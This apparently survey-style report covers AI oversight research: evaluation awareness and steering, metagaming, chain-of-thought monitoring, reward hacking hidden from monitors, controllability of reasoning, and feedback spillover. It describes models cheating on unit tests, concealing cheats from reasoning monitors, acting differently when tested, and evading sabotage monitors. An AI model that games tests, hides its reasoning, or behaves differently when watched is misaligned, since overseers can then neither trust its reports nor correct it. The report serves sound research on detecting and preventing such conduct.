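Delaying a model's text does not by itself change the wording. Beam's server held back each token until the probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users, this reduced the server's output by 4.8% when the probe shared the model's hardware and by 0.6% when the probe had its own processor. In the shared setup, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

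Blocking changes which answers people see. Suppose 20 of 1,000 conversations are harmful and the operator blocks every conversation the probe flags. At the rates Alfano and colleagues measured on their test set, this removes about 19 of the 20 harmful conversations and about 53 harmless ones. About 1 of 800 remaining conversations is then harmful, compared with 1 of 50 before blocking, although the model is as likely to misbehave as before. An on/off comparison therefore has to use the model's output before blocking.

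Milder responses to an alert interfere less. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an alert from the first stage sends the exchange to a more accurate classifier instead of triggering a refusal, so a false alarm at that stage usually only adds some computation. Alfano and colleagues suggest using alerts to steer the model toward a safe response. Reading a direction would then lead to adding one, with the side effects of steering.

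They also want to study using probe scores as a training signal. Training on the scores could reduce harmful behavior, or it could teach the model to produce activations that the probe no longer flags. They have not yet tested which would happen.

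## Models that recognize a test, and steering them not to

A safety test records how a model behaves in a staged situation. The test can affect that behavior only through the prefix, where the model may take a made-up company name or a web address ending in ".example" as a sign that it is being tested. Recognizing a test in this way is called evaluation awareness, a term that does not imply consciousness. The awareness is verbalized if the model mentions the test in its reasoning or answer, and unverbalized if it shows only in the model's activations.

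A test result can be meaningless if the model recognizes the test. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized the benchmark and decrypted its answers. Correct answers obtained this way don't measure how well the model searches.

### Telling a model about the test

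The simplest on/off comparison adds one sentence to the prompt. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested this on a task that tempts models to cheat, beginning the prompt with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The added sentence cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

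In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI compared safety tests with similar situations in real use. The tests gave agents long tasks with warnings, restrictions or obstacles along the way. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, the opposite of what one would expect from models that behave well for an examiner. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling the models they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective or an incorrect one moved their scores substantially in opposite directions.

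The two findings are compatible, because peralice's sentence announces a test and also states that the benchmark measures behavior, which hints that cheating will count against the model. A model that recognizes only that it is in a test might just as well treat finishing the task as the goal. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look either safer or less safe than it is in real use.

### The Hawthorne effect in reasoning models

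Psychologists call a change in people's behavior under observation the Hawthorne effect. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), at Microsoft, looked for a similar effect in QwQ, Qwen3 and Distill-Qwen, three open models with 32 billion parameters each. Their paper, *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, appeared at NeurIPS as *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*.

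Abdelnabi and Salem wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests. One version of each request named a plausible website or organization, and the other named an obviously fake one. They used a judge model to mark passages in the resulting reasoning that suggested the user was running a test. They then averaged the activations over each passage and trained a linear probe to tell these passages from ordinary ones. The probe classified 93% to 95% of new passages correctly.

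They then used the probe's direction for steering, but they edited the model's weights instead of adding a vector during generation. They picked the 800 rows of weights that pointed most nearly along the direction and changed each one:

w ← w + αm

Here w is a row of weights, m is the probe's direction for awareness, and α is the strength of the edit. A positive α amplifies awareness and a negative one suppresses it. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, QwQ's reasoning mentioned a test 23% of the time before steering, 55% with awareness amplified, and never with it suppressed.

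To see whether behavior changed too, they wrote 150 pairs of harmful tasks that required a tool call. In one pair, the model was asked to forge a transcript from either Stanford University or "Test University". A model counted as complying if it filled in the tool call, so no judge had to interpret the answer. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model complied with.

| Model and institution | No steering | Awareness suppressed | Awareness amplified |
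|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, real | 36.2 | 28.8 | 56.3 |
| QwQ, fictional | 69.7 | 53.0 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3, real | 20.1 | 41.8 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3, fictional | 37.5 | 68.0 | 42.2 |
| Distill-Qwen, real | 12.0 | 9.4 | 27.5 |
| Distill-Qwen, fictional | 20.8 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

Without steering, the models complied nearly twice as often when the institution was fictional as when it was real. Suppressing test awareness made QwQ safer and Qwen3 much less safe. Distill-Qwen's small drop on real institutions is only about four tasks and could be chance. Steering made no significant difference on HarmBench or the original pairs of requests, where a judge had to decide whether the model had complied.

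The effects may differ in direction because the reasoning about tests takes two forms. In some passages, the model reasons that the user may be checking whether it will refuse, so it should refuse. In others, it reasons that the website is fake and no one can get hurt, so it can comply. Abdelnabi and Salem acknowledge that the two often occur together, even in one sentence. Suppressing both would make a model safer if the belief that no one can get hurt usually decides the outcome, and less safe if the suspicion of being checked does.

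This doesn't fully explain Qwen3, because amplifying its awareness should then have made it refuse more, but compliance rose slightly. The edits also differed greatly in size, with α below 0.07 for amplifying and as low as −0.35 for suppressing. Some of Qwen3's jump of 22 to 31 points may therefore come from the size of the edit. Testing an equally large edit along an unrelated direction would show how much.

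The study also shows why researchers can't learn the effect of awareness by counting how often it accompanies good behavior. Amplifying awareness made QwQ comply more, even though in its unsteered output 16% of test-aware passages accompanied compliance, compared with 39% of other passages. Abdelnabi and Salem think the requests that produced no test-aware reasoning were less harmful, so the model had less reason to refuse them.

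### Metagaming during training

A model may also reason about who will grade or check its work without deciding whether it is in a test. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) calls this metagaming, after tabletop players who use knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. The term covers any reasoning, correct or not, about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario. A model in ordinary use is also metagaming if it follows a rule only because a monitor might catch a violation.

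In one test, a model fills in a private survey and then has to give a safety board a copy of its answers. OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it could lie because the board had no way to check the copy, but then considered that a hidden evaluation might compare the two versions.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined snapshots of o3 taken during reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of responses that mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. On ability tests the share stayed at zero, but metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test.

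Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In a test about falsifying logs, metagaming became steadily more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length. Incentives did have an effect, since reasoning about the evaluation increased over training when the prompt said that a high score would block the model's deployment, but did not increase significantly when it said that a low score would.

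More metagaming did not consistently mean better or worse behavior. In the survey test, o3's rate of misaligned actions ended up close to where it started. The changes between this stage and the released model also varied by test:

- In a coding task that can't be completed, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.
- In the test where a high score blocks deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.
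- In the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.

The log result could mean that the model improved, or it could partly mean that the model stopped writing its metagaming down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are still working on a way to tell the difference. They confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT responses they sampled from ordinary use.

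Reasoning about a grader matters most if it changes what the model does. To measure this, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained two copies of a model on invented articles and papers. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards one style of code and the user prefers the opposite style. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

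grader gap = (rate of the style in the first copy) − (rate of the style in the second copy)

If the first copy uses the style 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that followed the user would have a negative gap. Both sets of documents discuss the style, so comparing the two copies also cancels out the effect of the discussion alone.

Over o3's training, the gap tended to widen in the grader's favor, whether the opposing preference belonged to users or to OpenAI's leadership. Gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed small. The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. The late snapshot's honesty depended far more than the early one's on whether its documents said the grader rewards honesty or completing the task at any cost. A model like this could pass an honesty test because it recognizes what the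 test rewards, but be less honest where it expects a different reward.

### Suppressing awareness in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic estimates how much a model's awareness of being tested affects the results by suppressing that awareness inside the model and repeating the tests. It publishes the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) described an early example from the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing internal directions linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more.

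Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes four steering vectors built from pairs of prompts, in which one prompt indicated a test and the other did not. In one pair, the first prompt described the model as being tested through a simulated conversation, and the second described it as simply having a conversation with a user. The developers scaled the vectors so that a strength of 1 matched the average length of an activation in the middle layer. They then subtracted each vector at all layers with a strength of 0.1, roughly the most they could use before the model's output became abnormal.

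For comparison, the developers steered with control vectors made from sentence pairs unrelated to alignment, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Anthropic calls these random vectors, but the developers made them the same way as the awareness vectors.

The main test was an automated audit, in which another model puts the target through many scenarios and scores its behavior. Anthropic repeated the experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with three new vectors, which represent recognizing a test, someone monitoring the outputs, and behaving differently when observed.

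| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors that clearly increased misbehavior | One of four (testing or conversation) | All three |
| Behavior that increased most | Helping users with misuse, following harmful system prompts | Helping users with misuse |
| Misbehavior after steering, compared with unsteered models | Above Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, below Sonnet 4.5 | Below Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |
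| Control vectors | Much smaller effect | Smaller or no significant effect |

Anthropic plots the increases and describes them as moderate. Its card for Mythos Preview (2026) adds that deception scores rose slightly but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. The monitoring vector is directly relevant to whether recording changes behavior, because weakening the model's internal representation that someone reviews its outputs was enough to make it misbehave more.

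Several other tests of Opus 4.6 showed no such change. With or without steering, the model almost never resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research, framed someone for a crime, deceived users when instructed to, or told them what they wanted to hear. Its accuracy on biology questions didn't change either, so there was no sign that it had been hiding its abilities on them.

These experiments covered models from early 2026, and awareness has become more common since then. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. To get that figure, a judge scored what interpretability tools found in each transcript. But cheema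 finds little or no estimate in the card of how much awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. Awareness could have made the model look safer in most of those transcripts, or it could have made it look worse.

### What the increase in misbehavior means

Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of audits, and in 7% when its developers use a steering vector to suppress its awareness of being tested. If the vector only stops the model from recognizing the test, 7% is the better estimate for real use. If the vector also weakens refusal, the rate in real use could still be 4%, and the developers couldn't tell the two cases apart from these numbers alone.

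The results for Opus 4.6 give the first explanation some support. The vector that most reduced mentions of a test also most increased misbehavior. Experiments that change awareness of being tested in other ways have similar results. Hobbhahn reports that removing awareness makes models take more covert harmful actions and that inserting it makes them take fewer.

The kind of misbehavior fits the second explanation better, because a model that had become less inclined to refuse would help with misuse and follow harmful system prompts. Ordinary steering vectors also often overlap with the refusal direction. The control vectors don't rule this out, because a sentence about a train has little to do with refusal. A better control would use pairs that involve suspicion but no test, such as a dishonest customer and an honest one.

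Anthropic also suggests that wondering about a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, since an odd request for dangerous information can look the same whether it comes from a tester or a criminal. If so, suppressing the model's suspicion would remove a defense that also works in real use, and the steered result would overstate the danger.

We can't tell from a changed rate of misbehavior alone which of these processes produced it. In another experiment in the Mythos Preview card, the developers steered the model with a direction that represents unsafe and risky code. The model had been searching a computer for credentials. When the developers subtracted the direction, the model didn't consider the search and continued with ordinary methods. When they added a moderate amount, the model also searched less, but this time because it refused the task as unsafe.

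One way to separate the explanations is to steer the model in sessions where it shows almost no awareness of being tested. Anthropic looked for signs of awareness in Mythos Preview with a tool that translates activations into short descriptions, and found latent awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns from internal coding sessions, compared with some form of awareness in 7.6% of audit turns. If steering also increased misbehavior in realistic sessions like these, the vector would have to be doing something besides suppressing awareness. The sessions would need to include some harmful requests, because otherwise the experiment couldn't detect weaker refusal.

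Researchers could also subtract the part of the awareness vector that lies along the refusal direction and repeat the audit. A large drop in the effect would support the side-effect explanation, but a small drop would be weaker evidence against it, because most of the damage in Li and colleagues' experiments remained after the same correction.

A low rate of misbehavior after steering isn't fully reassuring either. For the blackmail test, Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and had another model describe the activations at those tokens. Steering nearly eliminated mentions of a test in the responses. It also substantially reduced how often the descriptions indicated that the model recognized a test without saying so, but that rate stayed fairly high. The model may therefore have avoided blackmail partly because its activations still represented the scenario as a test.

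### Whether models notice the steering

If a model can detect steering, then steering it not to recognize a test may itself reveal the test. Models without special training appear to detect steering unreliably. In an experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, researchers added concepts to Claude Opus 4.1's activations, and the model reported them only about 20% of the time.

Training makes steering much easier for models to detect. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report whether a steering vector had been added and which concept it represented. On concepts left out of the training, the best model detected 95.5% of the added vectors and named 71.2% of the concepts, and it never reported steering when there was none. Through training, the models learned to turn many different vectors, over successive layers, toward one shared direction that signals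 steering.

Although the trained models could detect steering, they were more susceptible to it than the originals on both factual and safety tests. A developer therefore can't assume that safety test results from a copy trained to report steering also apply to the original model.

If developers steer models only in tests, a model that detects steering without false alarms has conclusive evidence of a test, so steering meant to suppress one sign of the test would supply another. A model that behaves better under observation would then likely misbehave less than it does in real use, and the steered audit would underestimate the danger. A model like QwQ, which complied more when its test awareness was amplified, could make the audit overestimate the danger.

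The control vectors partly test whether detecting the steering caused the increase in misbehavior. If models detect many kinds of vector through a shared direction, they should notice the train vectors about as easily as the awareness vectors. The train vectors had little effect on behavior in Anthropic's audits, so detection alone probably did not cause the increase. Detection could still have hidden an even larger increase. There is no sign that Anthropic's models had learned to detect steering, but models trained repeatedly with steering in place could learn to.

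### Tests built from real conversations

Developers can avoid these problems by making the test resemble real use closely enough that the model has little to recognize. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* takes recent conversations with an existing model, removes details that identify the users, and has the new model continue from the same starting point. The new model's weights and activations are unchanged, so there are no side effects of steering to rule out.

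Outside researchers usually have no access to such conversations, so OpenAI tried the method on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Five of its models each wrote new final responses, and a judge model checked them for 19 kinds of misbehavior. OpenAI then compared the rates of misbehavior with its best estimates from real use. It warns that older public conversations may miss current failures or give the wrong rates, because people now use AI differently.

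Realistic tests are less suited to detecting rare and serious misbehavior. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 50,000, a sample of 100,000 would contain two cases on average, and about one sample in seven would contain none. Staged tests are designed partly to create situations that seldom arise, but these situations often look artificial. In a reused conversation, the earlier replies also come from the previous model. Because they are part of the new model's prefix, its answer may partly follow a style or a mistake that it would not have produced itself.

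Developers could also limit what models learn about tests. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes removing details of specific tests, training environments and oversight methods from models' training text. Cam presents this mainly as a conceptual argument, and the experiments are still under way. Filtering produces a different model, so unlike a realistic test, it can't show how an existing model behaves when it doesn't recognize a test.

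Hsu and Arnesen at OpenAI have begun tracking how models' behavior differs between tests and real use. This doesn't require hiding the tests, because a model that recognizes every test would still give accurate results if it behaved the same in both settings. Anthropic asks for this consistency in its constitution for Claude. But developers can make the full comparison only after a model's release, because it requires records of real use.

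## Training a model against a monitor of its reasoning

A record of a model's behavior in training or in real use can include its chain of thought as well as its actions. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues measured how much the reasoning adds to such a record. They then tested what happens to the record when a monitor's verdict becomes part of the model's reward.

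### What the reasoning reveals

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI watched the company's most advanced model at the time as it trained on programming tasks. In each task, the model had to add a feature to existing code, and it earned a reward if the code passed automatic checks called unit tests. A model can sometimes earn this reward without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking.

Two cheats spread to nearly all the tasks. In one, the model used a bug to exit the program before all the tests had run. In the other, it triggered an error that made the testing software skip tests.

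The monitor was GPT-4o, a less capable model than the one it monitored, prompted to look for cheating. One version read everything, including the monitored model's reasoning, while the other read only its actions (tool calls and final output). Both cheats leave a recognizable string in the code, so the researchers could find them afterwards with a text search and check the monitors against the results.

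| | Monitor that read the reasoning | Monitor that saw only actions |
|---|---|---|
| Early exits caught | 93% | 40% |
| Skipped tests caught | 97% | 80% |
| Both cheats together (recall) | 95% | 60% |
| Flags that the text search confirmed (precision) | 77% | 81% |

Out of 100 cheats, the monitor with access to the reasoning would miss 5, and the monitor without access would miss 40. The precision figures for both are probably too low, because the monitors looked for any kind of cheating, and a flag for a different kind counts here as a false alarm.

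The 95% applies to two simple cheats that people would soon have found anyway. The researchers noticed the early exits at about the same time as the monitor, but the monitor detected the skipped tests first. But the monitor also caught cheats that worked on only a few tasks, such as decompiling a leftover file that contained the reference solution. The researchers had come across few cheats that the monitor missed, but they had not searched systematically, so the total is unknown.

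The reasoning is informative because the model's next steps depend on it. Once a model has written that a task looks hard and that it could skip some tests, it is more likely to cheat.

### Putting the monitor in the reward

For the main experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced model on the same kind of task and deliberately let it cheat by editing the unit tests and the testing software, although they instructed it not to in the prompt. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed every test with the edits in place but failed at least one after they undid the edits. This measure misses other cheats, such as writing the expected answers directly into the code, but editing the tests was the easiest cheat to learn.

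One copy of the model earned its reward from the test results alone. The other earned a reward only if its solution passed the tests and a GPT-4o monitor did not flag it. The monitor read only the model's reasoning, not its actions.

The copy trained on test results cheated more and more, and wrote openly about it. Halfway through training, the monitor caught almost every cheat.

At first, the copy trained against the monitor did clearly better, solving more tasks honestly than the other copy and cheating no more. It kept its lead in honest solutions throughout training and cheated less overall, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to near zero. In a typical example, the model's reasoning mentions a few ways to fix the code and some files worth checking, but the model then rewrites a test so that it always passes.

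The researchers plotted these rates without giving exact values, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the first copy cheats on 60 tasks out of 100 and the monitor flags 57 of those 60, while the second cheats on 30 and the monitor flags 1. A developer who saw only the flags would see a 98% drop and conclude that the problem was almost solved, although cheating had fallen only by half.

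### Why the mention disappears before the cheating

The new reward depends on the test results and the monitor's flag, so it treats some very different outputs alike.

| Output | Reward from tests alone | Reward from tests and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 1 | 1 |
| Cheat that the reasoning mentions | 1 | 0 |
| Cheat that the reasoning leaves out | 1 | 1 |
| Failed attempt | 0 | 0 |

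Suppose that in 100 attempts at a hard task, the model produces 1 honest solution, 60 open cheats, 4 silent cheats and 35 failures. With the monitor in the reward, only the honest solution and the silent cheats score 1, so the average reward is 0.05. Training then raises the probability of each of those five outputs with a weight of 0.95 and lowers the probability of each of the other 95 with a weight of 0.05. Silent cheats are four times as common as honest solutions, so they receive four times as much reinforcement in total, and more as they become more common.

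On an easier task, where the model solves the problem honestly in 30 of 100 attempts, the same reward mostly reinforces honest work. A mixture of easy and hard tasks may be why the experiment produced both more honest solutions and more hidden cheating.

Silent cheating also requires the model to learn less than solving the task honestly would. A model that already edits tests can keep doing so and change only a sentence or two of its reasoning, whereas an honest solution may require programming skill it lacks. The model need not intend to deceive anyone, because training makes unflagged outputs more common.

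Leaving the plan out of its reasoning works only if the model can cheat without planning in writing. Editing a test is easy enough, but decompiling a file and extracting its solution may not be. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such simple cheats went undetected only because the monitor couldn't see the model's actions. A monitor that could see the edits would have been harder to evade, but training against it would still have rewarded any cheat that looked innocent in both the reasoning and the code. The researchers also expect more capable models to manage harder cheats without written reasoning.

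### Rejecting flagged answers

A developer can also leave the monitor out of training and use it only to screen finished answers. Baker and colleagues had each copy of the model retry a task until the monitor accepted its answer, up to 32 attempts.

Midway through training, the copy trained on test results often used up all 32 attempts. If the monitor had flagged 90% of its attempts at a task, it would have flagged all 32 only about 3% of the time. At 99%, it would have flagged all 32 72% of the time. The model must therefore have written about cheating in nearly every attempt at those tasks. For the copy trained against the monitor, screening made almost no difference, because the monitor accepted nearly everything it produced.

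Early in training, the copy trained against the monitor produced more honest solutions than the other copy and had the same rate of cheating among accepted answers. About a quarter of the way through, cheating became much more common among its accepted answers, while the other copy's rate stayed low.

Screening doesn't change the model's weights, so the model goes on writing down its plans, and an operator who stores the rejected attempts keeps an informative record. But, like blocking flagged conversations, screening changes which answers people receive. If c is the share of attempts that cheat, r the monitor's recall and f the share of honest attempts that it wrongly flags, then with no limit on attempts

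share of cheats among accepted answers = c(1 − r) / [c(1 − r) + (1 − c)(1 − f)]

If a model cheats in 60% of its attempts, and the monitor catches 95% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts, about 7% of accepted answers are cheats. If the model cheats in 90% of its attempts, that share rises to 32%, even though the monitor is as accurate as before.

Every cheat that gets through is one the monitor missed, so running the same monitor on the accepted answers would find few or none of them. Someone who audits only those answers has much the same problem as after training against the monitor. An independent check, such as undoing the edits to the tests, would still find these cheats.

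Screening keeps unflagged cheats and unflagged honest work in the proportions the model produces, while training can shift those proportions toward whichever is easier to learn. Screening also takes more compute, since the model may make 32 attempts to deliver one answer or none.

### The case for training on reasoning anyway

Training against the monitor produced more honest solutions than training on test results alone, and answers took no extra compute once training was over. Many researchers had favored grading a model's steps as well as its results. The research organization Ought called this approach "safety by construction" because it rewards a model for reaching conclusions in ways that people endorse. Baker and colleagues agree that a developer who stopped training at the right moment would have a more capable and equally safe model.

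They reply that a developer usually can't tell when that moment has come. In the experiment, they could count cheats independently because they had planted the opportunity to cheat. Without such a count, a drop in flags could mean either that the model has stopped cheating or that it has stopped mentioning the cheating.

A developer could plant detectable cheats in some training tasks and stop training when the monitor began to miss them. This would be a useful warning, but only for the kinds of cheat someone thought to plant. Baker and colleagues don't know whether hidden cheating would appear in all kinds of task at once or at different times, so a model might still write openly about editing tests after it had stopped mentioning a subtler cheat.

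More recent work suggests that the choice of reward matters more than whether developers train on reasoning at all. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor or labels. Their measure is mutual information. For a single output, the information that the reasoning provides is

log₂ [p(output | prompt, reasoning) / p(output | prompt)]

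and mutual information is the average of this quantity. If a cheat has a probability of 50% given the prompt alone and 90% given the reasoning as well, the reasoning provides 0.85 bits. If the reasoning describes an honest repair and so lowers the probability of the cheat to 10%, the figure is −2.3 bits. A silent cheat therefore scores worse than an open one, the opposite of what happens under the monitor's reward.

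Bakker and Anwar tested this on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, including one that had learned to get past a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. In models with undamaged reasoning, monitors also became better at predicting unsafe responses. However, mutual information doesn't require readable reasoning. A private code that perfectly predicted the output would score as well as plain English, so developers would still need to check that people and monitors can follow the text.

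### The monitorability tax

Baker and colleagues recommend against putting strong training pressure on the reasoning of advanced models, even if that means releasing a slightly less capable model, as in their experiment, or using more computation. They call this sacrifice a monitorability tax. Shorter reasoning takes less computation, but it gives a monitor less to read, and penalizing length could lead a model to do more of its reasoning in its activations.

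Developers can avoid part of the tax by showing users a summary of the model's reasoning. Suppose someone asks how to make a dangerous chemical, and the model reasons through some of the details before refusing. The developer can't show that reasoning to the user, but training the model to leave such details out might also teach it to leave out its own harmful intentions. Instead, a separate model can write a summary that follows the developer's content rules, while the monitor reads the original. Summaries also make it harder for competitors to train their own models on the reasoning.

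Some training pressure can still reach the reasoning. If users choose between two answers, each shown with a summary of the model's reasoning, and the developer trains on their choices, the reasoning again affects the reward. Rewarding only the answer can also change the reasoning.

Even a monitor that isn't part of the reward can have a slight effect if developers act on what it finds. OpenAI used its monitor's flags to decide which bugs in the training tasks to investigate and fix. Suppose a model exploits ten bugs and its reasoning reveals eight of them. Once the developers fix those eight, the only exploits that still earn a reward are the two its reasoning didn't reveal. Baker and colleagues had seen no evidence of this effect in practice but consider it possible.

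In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies and institutes recommended in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability, since it may be fragile. OpenAI has committed not to put training pressure directly on the reasoning of its most advanced models, though it has graded reasoning by accident.

### How far models can shape their reasoning when asked

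Even without training against a monitor, a model might change its reasoning because it has information that someone is reading it. Researchers call the ability to make such changes controllability. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a test of controllability that combines more than 13,000 questions and tasks with instructions about the reasoning itself, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words.

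Thirteen models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule but kept breaking it. Larger models complied somewhat more often, as did models told about the monitoring. Longer reasoning made the instructions harder to follow, and reinforcement learning on mathematics cut one small open model's compliance score by more than a factor of ten.

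OpenAI found the low scores reassuring but noted that direct training pressure could still make reasoning harder to monitor. Baker and colleagues' experiment shows why that caveat is needed. Training can remove the incriminating parts of a model's reasoning even if the model can't disguise its reasoning on request.

Six months later, the scores were much higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares three models on reasoning of similar length (750 to 1,250 tokens), because shorter reasoning is easier to control.

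| Model | Reasoning that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It filled its reasoning with a description of a quiet, sunlit room and still answered correctly.

Astra's controllability increased during reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models. The increase coincided with a greater ability to complete tasks without written reasoning. OpenAI is still investigating the cause, but is fairly confident that it did not directly grade the reasoning to any significant degree. If so, keeping monitors out of the reward isn't enough to keep controllability low.

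Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which it was told to, and following an instruction to write about a sunlit room is different from hiding a plan without being asked. In one test, however, just telling Astra about a monitor sometimes led it to shorten its reasoning enough to get past a monitor that read only that reasoning.

Astra's reasoning was also less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's when nobody had asked it to hide anything, mostly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer reasoning, but didn't close everywhere. In one set of health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification.

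Actions have therefore become a more important part of the record. OpenAI instructed Astra to secretly commit sabotage during ordinary programming work. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading monitors that read only its reasoning, but it almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that also checked its actions. Some misbehavior is still hard to recognize from actions alone. For example, if a model deliberately does badly on a test, its answers may look like honest mistakes.

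OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs for a task inside unrelated text. A plan that takes long reasoning should therefore still show in what the model writes, although models can do more and more without written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models (models before reinforcement learning) and some architecture changes improve models' ability to work without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. Based on these trends, the researchers expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that, in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, many properties that make models monitorable are weakening,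 some faster than the institute had anticipated.

OpenAI no longer relies on the reasoning alone. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system that starts with probes on the model's activations, which can work even when the model writes no reasoning. Other models then review and investigate suspicious behavior before people respond.

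## Grading only the answer, and asking for a separate report

Developers have tried two ways to keep reward from distorting a model's record of its own behavior. One is to hide the chain of thought from whatever grades the answer. The other is to ask the model, after it has answered, for a separate report on what it did, and to reward that report only for honesty.

After a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning learned to cheat without mentioning it, OpenAI proposed hiding the reasoning from the monitor during training. Drori, Marks and colleagues found that this precaution isn't enough (*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, 2025; ICLR 2026). When they penalized something only in a model's answers, it also became rarer in the reasoning, an effect called feedback spillover.

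### How a grade for the answer reaches the reasoning

Let x be the prompt, c the reasoning and a the answer. The reward R(a) depends only on the answer. Reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward

J = Σ p(c, a | x) · R(a)

where the sum runs over every possible pair of reasoning and answer. The training program needs the gradient of J, written ∇J, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises J fastest. R(a) doesn't depend on the weights, and ∇p equals p · ∇log p, so

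∇J = Σ p(c, a | x) · R(a) · ∇log p(c, a | x)

The program estimates this sum from sampled outputs. Because the model writes the reasoning before the answer, p(c, a | x) is p(c | x) times p(a | x, c), and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Each sampled output therefore contributes

R(a) · ∇log p(c | x) + R(a) · ∇log p(a | x, c)

The left-hand term changes the probability of the reasoning. It must include the answer's reward, even though the grader never sees the reasoning, because otherwise the model couldn't learn which reasoning leads to correct answers. But the term also reinforces any reasoning that leads to answers the grader scores highly for reasons other than correctness.

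Suppose a model always solves a task by reading the solution from a file. It earns 1 point, or 0 if its answer mentions the file. Its reasoning mentions the file half the time. When it does, the answer does too 60% of the time, compared with 10% otherwise. Reasoning that mentions the file therefore earns 0.4 points on average, and reasoning that doesn't earns 0.9. The overall average is 0.65, so training makes reasoning that mentions the file less likely, with an average weight of 0.25, and other reasoning more likely, with the same weight. Drori and colleagues call this conditional spillover, because later text is conditioned on earlier text.

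The right-hand term can also change the reasoning. It makes the model less likely to mention the file in its answer, and because the same weights produce the reasoning, the model may become less likely to mention the file there too. This is called parametric spillover, after the shared parameters (weights), and it would remain even if the program deleted the left-hand term.

### Three tasks with a penalty on the answer

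Drori and colleagues tested for spillover in three settings. In each, they rewarded the model for completing a task and penalized some feature of its output. They also checked the reasoning for that feature, but never used the result in training.

In the first setting, Qwen3-8B had to solve a text puzzle and submit its answer to a Python script. The researchers had randomized the accepted answer, so the only reliable way to pass was to open the script and read the answer stored there. One version of the penalty applied when the output contained the word "verifier", the prompt's name for the script. The model still nearly always submitted the accepted answer, but the word almost disappeared from its reasoning. In another version, a judge model penalized any mention of reading the script. The share of reasoning the judge flagged fell from 17% without the penalty to 6% with it. A monitor using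 this check would have missed most cases even without the penalty.

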